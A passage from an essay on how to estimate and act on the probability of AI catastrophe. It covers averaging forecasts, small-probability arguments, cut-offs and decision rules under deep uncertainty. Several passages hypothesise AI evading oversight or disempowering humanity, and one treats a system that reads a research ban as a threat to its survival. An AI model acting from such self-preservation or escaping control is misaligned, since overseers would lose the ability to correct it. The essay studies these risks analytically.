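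For this panel, the choice of pooling method matters more than the corrections in the table. Averaging probabilities gives 32.0%, above Jones's 29% cutoff for giving up AI, while averaging log-odds gives 9.3%, well below it. None of the corrections moves either result across the cutoff.

Both methods can give one person a great deal of influence. The pessimist's 99% contributes 19.8 of the 32.0 percentage points in the average of probabilities. Averaging log-odds gives extreme optimists more influence than averaging probabilities does. If the lowest estimate were one in a million instead of 0.01%, the average of log-odds would fall from 9.3% to 3.9%, while the average of probabilities would remain 32.0%. If one person answered exactly zero and nobody answered 100%, the log-odds method would give zero whatever the others answered.

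### The dispute over *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*

The choice of average was central to a dispute over *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The fund had said it would make a major change of direction if it lowered its estimate of AI risk to 3%. The essay's best estimate was about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming people build AGI.

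The estimate came from a survey of 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Respondents gave a probability for each of six steps to catastrophe, including safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

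The essay argued that averaging the answers to each step hides the uncertainty. Its writer picked a random respondent's answer to each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half the results were below 3%, because one very low answer makes the whole product small and even a 100% answer to another step can't raise it. The writer averaged the log-odds of the 5,000 results to get 1.6%.

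But the ordinary average of the same results was about 9.6%, six times as high as the 1.6% figure. The gap comes entirely from averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. Simulating the uncertainty can't explain it, because when each answer is drawn independently at random, the average of the products equals the product of the steps' ordinary averages, apart from chance variation.

Critics argued that 1.6% was the wrong figure for decisions about money, and the simulation's own results support them. About 5% of the results put the risk at 50% or more. If each result is equally likely to describe the real world, the overall probability of catastrophe is at least 2.5%, even if the rest put it at zero.

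Insurance works the same way. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be a good model that breaks down 1% of the time or a bad one that breaks down 49% of the time. An insurer that covers many such machines will pay out on a quarter of them. Averaging the log-odds gives 9%, and an insurer that set its premiums by that figure would soon lose money.

Another objection was that the simulation mixed answers from people with very different views. Someone who thinks safe AI will be easy to build may also expect people to be able to stop a dangerous system. If one person gives every step a 10% chance and another gives every step 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average about 47%. But if each step's answer comes from either person at random, the average overall estimate is only 2.6%. Most of these mixed sets of answers describe a view that neither person holds.

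The essay's writer tested this by multiplying each respondent's own six answers together. The ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, while the average of log-odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. He accepted that correlated answers were a weakness, but thought a difference of this size mattered little when estimates already varied by factors of ten or more. He also said his main point was the spread of possible risks, not the choice of average.

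Defenders of averaging log-odds have a reasonable case when forecasters have different evidence about the same event. They cite two large studies in which this method produced more accurate forecasts than averaging probabilities. One suggested compromise is to average log-odds when combining experts' overall judgements, and probabilities when choosing between incompatible models of the world.

Calculating expected loss requires averaging probabilities, weighted by how likely each view is to be right, which follows from the same formula as the error weight. A panel could still use log-odds to combine its members' evidence, then multiply the resulting probability by V. But months of argument in the 2022 tournament did little to reduce disagreement among AI forecasters, which suggests that the disagreement comes mainly from different views of how AI will develop rather than from evidence that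 only some of them have. If so, averaging probabilities is the better method for a panel on AI risk.

The weights needn't be equal. If the panel of five gave the pessimist's view a 5% chance of being right instead of 20%, and divided the rest equally among the others, its average would fall from 32.0% to 19.4%, below Jones's 29% cutoff. A panel that finds 32.0% too high can give the pessimist's view less weight and explain why, but it shouldn't switch to log-odds just because they produce a lower number.

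The dispute may not matter for cheap measures. According to the essay, most work to reduce AI risk that was cost-effective before will remain so at 1.6%. A $10 billion research programme that removes 1% of the risk has a threshold of about 0.09%, far below both 1.6% and 17.3%. But the one-year pause that removes a tenth of the risk has a threshold of 5.5%, so whether to support it depends on which figure one accepts.

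## The objection that the argument inflates every small probability

A 10% error weight and a 10% fallback raise the optimist's estimate from 0.01% to about 1%, but that calculation isn't specific to AI. Someone could use the same two numbers to raise the probability of an alien invasion, or of a god who punishes unbelievers, from 0.01% to about 1%. If the method works for every imaginable disaster, it can't show that AI deserves more attention than the rest.

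In late 2025, the philosophers Richard Yetter Chappell and David Thorstad debated similar reasoning about longtermism, the view that influencing the far future should be a leading priority because so many people may live in it.

### Chappell's case for high expected stakes

Ord and colleagues point out that when a calculation produces a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is flawed can matter more than the probability itself. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) extends this point from probabilities to the stakes of a decision.

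1. We don't know which model of the future is right, so we should divide our credence, or degree of belief, among several.
2. To find the expected stakes, we multiply the stakes in each model by our credence in it and add up the results.
3. At least one credible model implies extremely high stakes, and even a 1% credence is enough to make it count.
4. No model with equally high stakes in the opposite direction cancels it out.
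5. The expected stakes are therefore extremely high, whatever the other 99% of our credence implies.

Suppose we have 99% credence in a model where preventing extinction is worth 1 unit, and 1% in a model where it is worth a million. The expected value is about 10,001 units. Doubling the value in the likelier model adds less than one unit, while halving the credence in the unlikely model subtracts about 5,000. The result depends almost entirely on the unlikely model, just as the optimist's corrected estimate depends almost entirely on ε and q.

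Chappell's main example is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk doesn't fall, preventing one catastrophe may achieve little. At a constant risk of 20% per century, for example, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries.

In a 2022 paper, Thorstad argued that the hypothesis is probably false and that the case for reducing existential risk may be weaker as a result. Chappell replies that a probably false hypothesis can still account for most of an expected value. To show that the expected stakes are low, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis has a vanishingly small probability.

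Chappell uses the same reasoning against the claim that we are clueless about the long-term effects of our actions. He thinks some credence that we can predict them is enough, but DiGiovanni objects that this fails when expectations are imprecise.

### Thorstad's reply and Chappell's answers

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to defending an implausible claim by giving it a small probability without offering new evidence. He thinks people use this defense for the time of perils hypothesis and for the claim that AI poses a serious near-term risk that we can reduce.

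High-stakes claims are easy to invent. According to Pascal's Wager, we should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A standard objection is that a different god might punish the same belief forever. Thorstad adds a "time of carols", in which someone ties up everyone in the future and makes them listen to Christmas carols without end. He thinks we should respond by showing that this future is implausible, because inventing a happier one to balance it would only lead to more invented scenarios.

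Most such stories must also have tiny probabilities because they can't be true together. Thorstad would readily put the time of carols below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils is less absurd, but the versions that imply astronomical value make several strong claims. The risk must be very high this century, perhaps 10–20%, then fall within a few centuries to between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of that level, and stay there for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

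Finally, each appeal to a small probability lowers a project's expected value. If the case for a project needs twelve independent claims to be true and each has a 1% chance, the chance that all twelve are true is 10⁻²⁴. An estimate of 10³⁰ future people then shrinks to an expected one million. Thorstad thinks longtermists can perhaps rely on a small probability once, but not a dozen times.

Chappell replied in comments on a copy of Thorstad's post. He said people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible before anyone has argued for them. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extreme, including what he takes to be a refusal to consider that people might settle other star systems within two thousand years. In his view, neither side can assume its starting probabilities are correct and leave the other to do all the arguing. He added that a house fire is implausible in the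 sense that nobody expects one, yet people still insure against it.

On rival hypotheses, Chappell pointed out that he had already made an exception for possibilities that cancel out. He doesn't think the time of carols qualifies, because it is far less credible than the time of perils. Another commenter, David Mathers, supported this judgement by arguing that the carols story is much more specific, while risk could fall in many different ways. He added that people generally want humanity to survive and will work towards it, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols.

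A third commenter noted that many moderate losses can together offset one large gain, so cancellation doesn't need a single opposite possibility. This matters when someone estimates the net value of an action, such as safety research that might also speed up dangerous AI. It doesn't affect the estimated probability of catastrophe, because probabilities can't be negative and a second way for AI to cause disaster can't offset the first.

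Thorstad replied that his academic readers already know that small probabilities can matter, and that the interesting disagreements are about what those probabilities are. Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him, saying he had used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the right figure is negligible.

Chappell is right that "probably false" doesn't mean "safe to ignore". But his argument gives no reason to choose 1% over 10⁻¹⁵, and the optimist who is told to move from 0.01% to 1% needs that reason.

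### The points that bear on AI risk

Much of the exchange is about V, the value that a catastrophe would destroy, and the correction to an AI estimate changes only p.

| Claim in dispute | Quantity it affects |
|---|---|
| AI could cause a permanent disaster this century | Catastrophe estimate, p |
| Existential risk will later fall and stay low | Value at stake, V |
| An enormous number of people could live in the future | Value at stake, V |
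| Spending can noticeably lower the risk from AI | Tractability |

The optimist could therefore agree with everything Thorstad says about the far future and still have to multiply his expected loss by a hundred. He could also support safety spending to protect people alive today, without giving any credence to a time of perils.

Claims about V matter to someone whose case for spending depends on future generations, but a long future may require a weaker assumption than Thorstad's version of the time of perils hypothesis. A commenter on Chappell's post argued that people who believe in a time of perils must consider extinction almost impossible in later centuries, which sounds as overconfident as dismissing the hypothesis. The commenter withdrew the argument after realising that the risk can fall slowly.

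Suppose the risk is 10% this century, 5% in the next and 10%/N in the Nth, which is still 0.1% in the hundredth. Humanity would then have about a 19% chance of surviving for ten million centuries, or a billion years. To reach this result, one has to believe that the risk will keep falling, but not that it will drop suddenly.

Thorstad's other points also apply to p. The optimist needs evidence for his fallback probability, and he has to divide probability between AI catastrophe and other hypotheses.

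### How many probabilities the correction can raise

Suppose someone considers 200 mutually exclusive catastrophes, perhaps because each would be the event that ended humanity, and gives each a 0.01% chance. The total is 2%. Raising each chance to 1% would make the total 200%, which is impossible.

The error is giving each of the 200 outcomes a 10% fallback probability. If one flaw would undermine the reasoning about all 200, the fallbacks are probabilities of rival outcomes in the same situation, so they can't add up to more than 100% and can average at most 0.5%. A 10% error weight then raises the average estimate from 0.01% to at most 0.059%, about six times the original.

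With 1,000 mutually exclusive hypotheses, splitting the fallback probability evenly gives each one 0.1%. The 10% error weight then adds 0.01 percentage points to each, so an estimate of 0.01% becomes 0.019%. For that estimate to rise a hundredfold, to 1%, the hypothesis would need a fallback probability of about 10%, and at most ten mutually exclusive hypotheses can have one that high.

The limit is looser if the reasoning about each catastrophe could fail separately, because the fallbacks then describe different situations and may add up to more than 100%. But the corrected estimates must still be consistent with each other. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that none of the catastrophes will happen can assign a 1% chance to at most ten of them.

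Many unlikely events, such as an earthquake in Chile and a banking crisis in Norway, don't exclude one another, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100%. But someone who raises the probabilities of 10,000 such events from 0.01% to 1% should expect about 100 of them to happen instead of one. If only a handful do, the corrections were far too large.

An even split depends on how one divides up the possibilities, so it isn't neutral either. If "AI catastrophe" is one of 1,000 hypotheses, its fallback is 0.1%. If 100 of the 1,000 describe different ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, their combined fallback is 10%, and the optimist's estimate again rises a hundredfold. He can't choose between these divisions by counting hypotheses. He needs some reason to think AI is more dangerous than most of the things people could worry about.

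### Reasons for a fallback near 10%

One such reason is that many people who study AI take its danger seriously, while nobody takes the time of carols seriously as a danger. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. With a 10% error weight, a 5% fallback raises the optimist's estimate 51-fold, to 0.51%. A fallback of 14.4%, the mean answer, raises it 145-fold.

A group's average may even be too low for the optimist's fallback, which should exclude the estimates of people who share his reasoning. Suppose a group's average is 5%, and half of its members share his reasoning and his estimate of 0.01%. The other half must then average about 10%, so he should use that figure as his fallback.

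But expert opinion depends on which experts one asks. Superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction was only 0.38%. Thorstad reports that almost all his academic readers have less confidence than he does in many of the claims he criticises. One journal editor rejected his paper on whether AI would seek power partly because the arguments it criticised seemed too weak to deserve a reply. Mathers doubts that philosophers are so dismissive, since leading journals regularly publish longtermist work. The rejection is weak evidence about the probability of disaster, but surveys of AI researchers aren't neutral either, because the respondents chose to work on AI.

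We can get a fallback more directly from the arguments behind the experts' worries. Bentham's Bulldog reached his estimate of 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five steps to disaster. Suppose the optimist is confident because he thinks one of those steps won't happen, and he is wrong. We can then set that step's probability to 100% and keep Bentham's Bulldog's figures for the other four. The table applies a 10% error weight to the result.

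| What the optimist relied on | Fallback if he is wrong | 0.01% becomes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 2.9% | 0.30% | Rises 30-fold |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 8.6% | 0.87% | Rises 87-fold |
| Better methods make them safe | 8.6% | 0.87% | Rises 87-fold |
| People shut them down after a near miss | 6.5% | 0.66% | Rises 66-fold |
| AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 3.2% | 0.33% | Rises 33-fold |

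If he was relying on safety training, the fallback comes to 8.6%, which is close to 10% without anyone having assumed that figure. But the figures for the other four steps are still one blogger's guesses, and halving each of them would divide the fallback by 16, to about 0.5%.

An optimist with several independent reasons also needs a smaller correction. Suppose he thinks ordinary training will work and that people will shut down a dangerous system if training fails, and either would be enough to keep the risk at 0.01%. If each belief has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 1% chance that both are. His fallback estimate for that case is higher, at 21.6%, because two safeguards have failed, but his overall estimate rises only to 0.23%, 23 times the original.

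Analogies give much less guidance because they can support almost any probability. People who worry about AI often compare it to the arrival of a more intelligent species, while people who don't worry compare it to earlier technologies. The arrival of humans went badly for many other animals. Under Laplace's rule of succession, counting 50 major technologies that caused no permanent global disaster gives about a 2% chance that the next one will, while counting 1,000 gives 0.1%. The historical record doesn't show how many inventions count as major or whether superintelligence belongs on the list.

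The arguments about AI are the best of these reasons, and they support a fallback of several per cent more easily than one of exactly 10%, so a 30-fold rise is about as defensible as a hundredfold one. The method doesn't inflate every small probability, because the correction depends on having arguments like these. A few other dangers have comparable ones. In an interview published as *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen cites Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 existential risk from engineered pandemics in the next hundred years. An optimist about pandemics may therefore need a correction too, but no such arguments support correcting someone's estimate of the probability of endless carols.

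### Whether the corrected estimate amounts to Pascal's mugging

Even a well-supported correction may look suspicious if most of the resulting expected value comes from a huge stake. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) traces the standard example, *Pascal's mugging*, to a 2009 paper by Nick Bostrom and earlier informal discussions. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension if you hand over a little money. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the promised reward is big enough, the expected value of paying exceeds the cost. If you refuse, the stranger can promise more.

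People routinely act on risks of 1%, and the case for acting on a 1% chance of AI catastrophe doesn't need a vast stake. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, for example, saving the lives of Americans now alive could be enough to justify a $10 billion research programme.

Some arguments for reducing extinction risk do resemble the mugging. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gives a 0.01% chance to an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. That makes the expected number 10⁴⁸, so lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would add 10²⁸ expected lives. With a future this large, almost any reduction in the risk would be enough to decide the choice.

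Bentham's Bulldog argues that the expected value stays modest only if probabilities shrink in proportion to the reward, and that any real doubt about whether they do leaves it enormous. A commenter on the post objects that in ordinary life, expected payoffs often fall as the promised reward grows, and sees no reason why astronomical rewards should be different. Bentham's Bulldog's argument is the same as Chappell's, so it also needs a reason for the credence it assumes.

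Some philosophers avoid the mugging by treating probabilities below a cut-off as zero. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) defends this approach. Thorstad mistakenly describes the paper as a defence of fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large gain can beat any certain good. Thorstad mentions cut-offs from Condorcet, Borel and Monton, and Kosonen adds one from Buffon, who chose the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignore.

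Before applying a cut-off, we have to decide whether it applies to the total risk from AI or to the far smaller chance that a particular contribution averts a catastrophe. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending plausibly has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If every dollar contributes equally to that chance, we can calculate how much money it takes to reach each cut-off.

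| Cut-off | Probability | Spending needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | $690 million |
| Borel | 1 in a million | $100 million |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 cents |

The total risk passes all four tests even at the optimist's original 0.01%, which is exactly Buffon's cut-off. An estimate of one in a million would fail Buffon's and Condorcet's tests, but correcting it to 1% would put it far above both. Someone who uses cut-offs should therefore allow for their own mistakes before applying them, since an estimate may fall below a cut-off only because it is overconfident.

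On the same assumptions, a single $1,000 donation has a 1 in 100 billion chance of averting catastrophe, far below Borel's cut-off but well above Monton's. Kosonen considers this the strongest small-probability argument for ignoring existential risk, but she gives a reason to reject it. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a million defence systems each have an independent one in a million chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores chances that small, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, whereas firing all the systems would give about a 63% chance of stopping it.

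Kosonen concludes that a sensible rule has to consider what people can achieve together, and she thinks they can make a real difference to existential risk. Governments and large funders face this problem less often because they choose whole programmes. Suppose $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI. At the optimist's original estimate, the money would have a 1 in a million chance of averting catastrophe, which is below Condorcet's cut-off. At the corrected estimate of 1%, the chance would be 1 in 10,000, so the correction could persuade a funder who uses Condorcet's rule. For a $1,000 donation, the chance would be below Borel's cut-off and above Monton's at either estimate.

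Whether a cut-off excludes a risk also depends on how people describe the possibilities, as Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory*. A 1% risk of AI catastrophe spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 88 million for any particular hour. Someone who applied Borel's cut-off to each hour separately would ignore the entire risk. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes grouping neighbouring possibilities before discarding any, which would restore the 1%. But *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) warns that some ways of deciding which small probabilities to keep bring back the fanatical conclusions that cut-offs are supposed to prevent.

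Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* offers another reason to treat some tiny probabilities as zero: the evidence may be too coarse to measure them. This is persuasive for a $1,000 donation, since nobody can tell a 1 in 100 billion chance of success from no chance. It is a weaker reason for ignoring the total risk, because evidence too coarse to distinguish 0.01% from zero may also be too coarse to distinguish 0.01% from 1%.

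Thorstad thinks that even Monton's cut-off can rule out some longtermist projects once the case for them depends on enough doubtful claims. Eight independent claims with a 1% chance each have a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which is below the cut-off. This is a problem for arguments that require a time of perils, huge future populations and a particular theory of ethics all together. The case for a programme to protect people now alive from AI needs far fewer assumptions. If Greaves and MacAskill's figure is right, $1 billion would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today, at a cost of $12,500 each.

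The claim that spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe is more believable to someone with a higher estimate of the risk. The money would have to remove a tenth of the total risk if that estimate is 0.01%, but only a thousandth if it is 1%.

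## Choosing when no single probability can be defended

The optimist's correction can raise his estimate from 0.01% to anything between 0.05% and 1.21%, depending on the error weight and fallback he uses. If he can't defend one combination over the others, humility leaves him with a range instead of a single new estimate.

*Deep uncertainty* means that the evidence leaves a range of probabilities defensible. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a web page from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term more broadly, to include disagreement about which model describes a system and how to value the outcomes.

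Philosophers have debated whether people should reduce such uncertainty to a best guess. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, reports that Hilary Greaves thought a donor should perhaps "run the numbers" and pick whatever looks best in expectation. Andreas Mogensen called this view naive, because he thought no precise figure could reasonably summarise all the considerations relevant to a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation. Both explored *imprecise credences*, which represent a person's uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of one.

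### The case against giving a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify a specific probability of existential risk from AI. Forecasters have no similar past events to count, unlike car insurers, and no reliable theory, unlike astronomers estimating asteroid impacts. They have only their judgement, which people might trust if the forecasters had a good track record.

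A good forecasting record is almost no evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under a quadratic one. An optimist who wrongly raised his estimate from 0.01% to 1% would not learn of the mistake from his scores.

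Using the same two figures, they ask whether it matters if policymakers believe the risk is 1% instead of 0.01%. They say it matters a great deal if policymakers multiply the risk by billions of lives, since even 1% would then seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) doubts that anyone can defend even a range of probabilities. He examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which humanity could survive in four ways. AI may reach a technical limit, people may ban research into extremely powerful AI, AI may have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people may detect and disable dangerous systems. If each of these has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that humanity doesn't survive is 6.25%.

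There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If we add one catch-all possibility with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 3.1%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39%. Other refinements raise the risk. People may need trustworthy AI to oversee other AI, which would make oversight less likely to work if attempts to align AI have failed. On Grossi's figures, this raises the risk from the original 6.25% to 9.4%.

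These changes come from how people list the possibilities, not from new evidence about AI. They are a good reason to distrust an estimate that assigns 50% to everything unknown, but a weaker reason to reject every range, because someone with evidence about how well oversight works doesn't have to start from 50%.

A government that declines to give a number still has to decide what to fund. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. As with AI, those engineers had no large trials to draw on. The paper argues that people have to use rough probabilities based on expert judgement whenever doing nothing is itself one of the options.

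This shows that a government can't avoid choosing, but it may be able to choose without first agreeing on one probability.

### Five rules applied to one measure

Suppose a measure would halve the risk of catastrophe at a cost of 0.1% of V. If V is 340 million American lives at $10 million each, the measure costs $3.4 trillion, about a ninth of a year's US GDP. It is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%, which is 0.1% divided by a half. The optimist should reject the measure at his original estimate of 0.01% and accept it if his estimate rises to 1%.

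Suppose that, out of humility, the optimist can narrow the probability only to between 0.01% and 1%, and the pessimist only to between 90% and 99%. The table shows the expected loss at each end of each range, including the cost of the measure, as a percentage of V.

| | At the lowest probability | At the highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist, without the measure | 0.01% | 1% |
| Optimist, with the measure | 0.105% | 0.6% |
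| Pessimist, without the measure | 90% | 99% |
| Pessimist, with the measure | 45.1% | 49.6% |

*Maximin expected value* means choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad. The optimist's worst expected loss is 1% of V without the measure and 0.6% with it, so under this rule he should fund the measure.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less cautious rule, which takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best expected results. The measure lowers the optimist's worst-case loss by 0.4% of V and raises his best-case loss by 0.095% of V. If w is the weight on the worst case, he should fund the measure when 0.4w is greater than 0.095(1 − w), or when w is above about 19%.

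*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best choice at a given probability and selects the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If the optimist funds the measure and the risk is only 0.01%, he is worse off by 0.095% of V than if he had done nothing. If he does nothing and the risk is 1%, he is worse off by 0.4% of V than if he had funded it. Under this rule, he should fund the measure.

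Under a *unanimity rule*, he acts only if every probability in the range supports the same choice. The measure is worth its cost at 1% but not at 0.01%, so the rule does not settle the choice. If he then does nothing, he is also assuming that inaction is the right default.

*Robust decision making* is more for improving a plan than for accepting or rejecting it. As RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains, analysts start with a proposed decision and test it against many plausible futures. The DMDU Society (2017), an association for research on deep uncertainty, calls a plan robust if deep uncertainty only weakly affects its expected performance. The measure helps by that definition, because it halves the gap between the optimist's lowest and highest expected losses. But analysts would also find that it isn't worth its cost at any risk below 0.2%. They might then look for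 a cheaper version. One that cost a tenth as much and still halved the risk would lower the threshold to 0.02%.

| Rule | Range of 0.01% to 1% | Range of 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected value | Fund | Fund |
| Hurwicz | Fund if the worst case gets more than about 19% of the weight | Fund |
| Minimax regret | Fund | Fund |
| Unanimity | No verdict | Fund |
| Robust decision making | Worth its cost only above 0.2%, so look for a cheaper version | Worth its cost throughout |

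The pessimist would have funded the measure at 99% and should still do so under every rule. Humility could change her decision only if the measure were much more expensive. For example, halving the risk at a cost of 47% of V would be worthwhile at 99% but not at 90%. The optimist would have rejected the measure at 0.01%, and whether humility changes his decision depends on the rule he adopts.

### The single probability behind each rule

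Several of these rules amount to using a single probability, which the optimist couldn't defend. When a measure removes a known fraction of the risk, maximin leads to the same choice as using the top of the range, minimax regret to the same choice as using the midpoint, and Hurwicz's rule to the same choice as using a point between the two ends that depends on the weight. A measure passes the unanimity rule only if it is worthwhile at the bottom of the range.

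| Rule | Probability the optimist in effect uses | Probability the pessimist in effect uses |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate before humility | 0.01% | 99% |
| Maximin expected value | 1% | 99% |
| Minimax regret | 0.505% | 94.5% |
| Hurwicz, with 20% on the worst case | 0.21% | 91.8% |
| Unanimity, to approve a measure | 0.01% | 90% |

Maximin therefore favours spending even more strongly than the corrections in the opening example did. The optimist acts as if his estimate had risen a hundredfold, while the pessimist's doesn't fall. Unanimity has the opposite effect, because the optimist approves no new measures and the pessimist approves slightly fewer than before. Whoever chooses the rule can therefore make humility lead to more spending or to less.

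The top of the optimist's range matters far more than the bottom. Replacing 0.01% with zero lowers the midpoint only from 0.505% to 0.5%, but lowering the top to 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, lowers it to 0.195%. He should then narrowly reject the measure under minimax regret, although he should still accept it under maximin.

A commenter on the forum post *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* makes a related objection, calling a regret-based approach "fanatically worst case-focused". Leaving out the least likely cases would help, but the commenter thinks any cut-off would be arbitrary. The post's writer accepts the objection and replies that researchers have methods for selecting relevant scenarios, though these still require judgement.

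Refusing to give any range makes this problem worse. If every probability from 0% to 100% remains possible, maximin would justify spending up to half of V to halve the risk, and minimax regret up to a quarter of V. Under the unanimity rule, no measure with a net cost would be acceptable, because the risk might be zero. So Grossi's doubts about ranges could support spending as much as half of V or nothing, depending on the rule.

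### What to do when the probabilities disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. This is close to applying a unanimity rule to a range of probabilities that extends almost to zero. The measure in the example would pass such a rule only if it had other benefits worth at least 0.1% of V. Better computer security might qualify because it also protects people from ordinary crime.

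A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty cuts both ways, so policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason for treating the two sides differently. They argue that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictive policies has to justify the risk estimates behind them. This is a serious objection to using a speculative probability to justify banning AI. It is a much weaker objection to funding research, which costs taxpayers money but doesn't stop anyone from building or using AI.

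Agreement may also depend on how many choices people consider together. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh shows this with the precautionary principle, which she states roughly as a rule against policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Suppose AI companies make 1,000 decisions to release slightly more advanced systems, each of which adds 0.001 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A regulator who considers a single release sees a large benefit and a tiny risk, but one who considers all 1,000 together sees a risk of about 1% and may want to stop them.

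Vredenburgh concludes that a principle of robustness can't settle the matter, because the narrow and the broad view require different actions. The unanimity rule has the same problem, because regulators can agree on every probability and still disagree about which set of decisions to judge.

An estimate of AI risk also depends on how much safety work it assumes. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that we can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of developing products people want. An optimist's 0.01% may already assume a great deal of successful safety work. If so, it's the wrong figure for deciding whether to do that work, since the risk without it could be much higher.

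### When a safety measure might raise the risk

The measure in the example always halves the risk, but real safety work could increase it. Grossi gives the example of an attempt to ban research into very powerful AI. He suggests that funding for nuclear research largely disappeared after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chornobyl and Fukushima, so people still rely on older and less safe reactors. An alarming AI incident might similarly lead governments to cut AI research. If a powerful system emerged anyway, mostly by improving itself, people's methods of controlling it could be out of date. Grossi adds that the system might take the attempted ban as evidence that humanity threatened its survival.

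The 50% figures from the four-part model give rough numbers for his scenario. If nobody attempts a ban, three chances of survival remain and the risk is 12.5%. If a successful ban removes the risk and a failed one lowers the chance that oversight works from 50% to 25%, attempting a ban reduces the overall risk only if it has more than a one in three chance of success. If a failed ban also lowers the chance of alignment to 25%, that threshold rises to about 56%.

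Other measures could backfire too. Safety research may attract investment in more powerful systems by making AI more useful, and public warnings may do so too. One country's restraint may help a less careful rival take the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but they leave the argument for a later essay. The reader who said uncertainty cuts both ways also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor are making a confident claim about a subject on which they think others are too confident.

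Suppose the measure in the example could do anything from halving the risk to raising it by a tenth. The table again shows the optimist's expected loss as a percentage of V.

| Risk without the measure | No measure | Measure halves the risk | Measure raises the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.105% | 0.111% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Under maximin, the optimist should now reject the measure, because his worst expected loss is 1.2% of V with it and 1% without it. He should reject it even if it were free, because the worst case would still be 1.1%. He should also reject it under Hurwicz's rule, whatever the weight, because both its best and its worst results are worse than those of doing nothing. This is a weakness of the rule, which leaves out the possibility that the measure would reduce a 1% loss to 0.6%.

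Minimax regret still supports the measure, because the most the optimist could regret is 0.2% of V if he funds it and 0.4% if he doesn't. This would change only if the measure might raise the risk by more than 30%. The unanimity rule again gives no verdict.

The pessimist should also reject the measure under maximin, because it could turn a 99% risk into certain catastrophe. This holds whether she has a single estimate of 99% or a range from 90% to 99%. Minimax regret supports the measure in both cases. So her humility still doesn't change her decision, although the possibility that the measure backfires can.

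A higher estimate of the risk doesn't always strengthen the case for a measure that might backfire. If the measure has probability b of raising the risk by a tenth and otherwise halves it, then on average it removes a fraction 0.5 − 0.6b of the risk. At a risk of 1%, the measure is worth its cost if b is below two-thirds. If b is above five-sixths, the measure raises the risk on average, and multiplying the risk estimate by a hundred also multiplies the measure's expected harm by a hundred.

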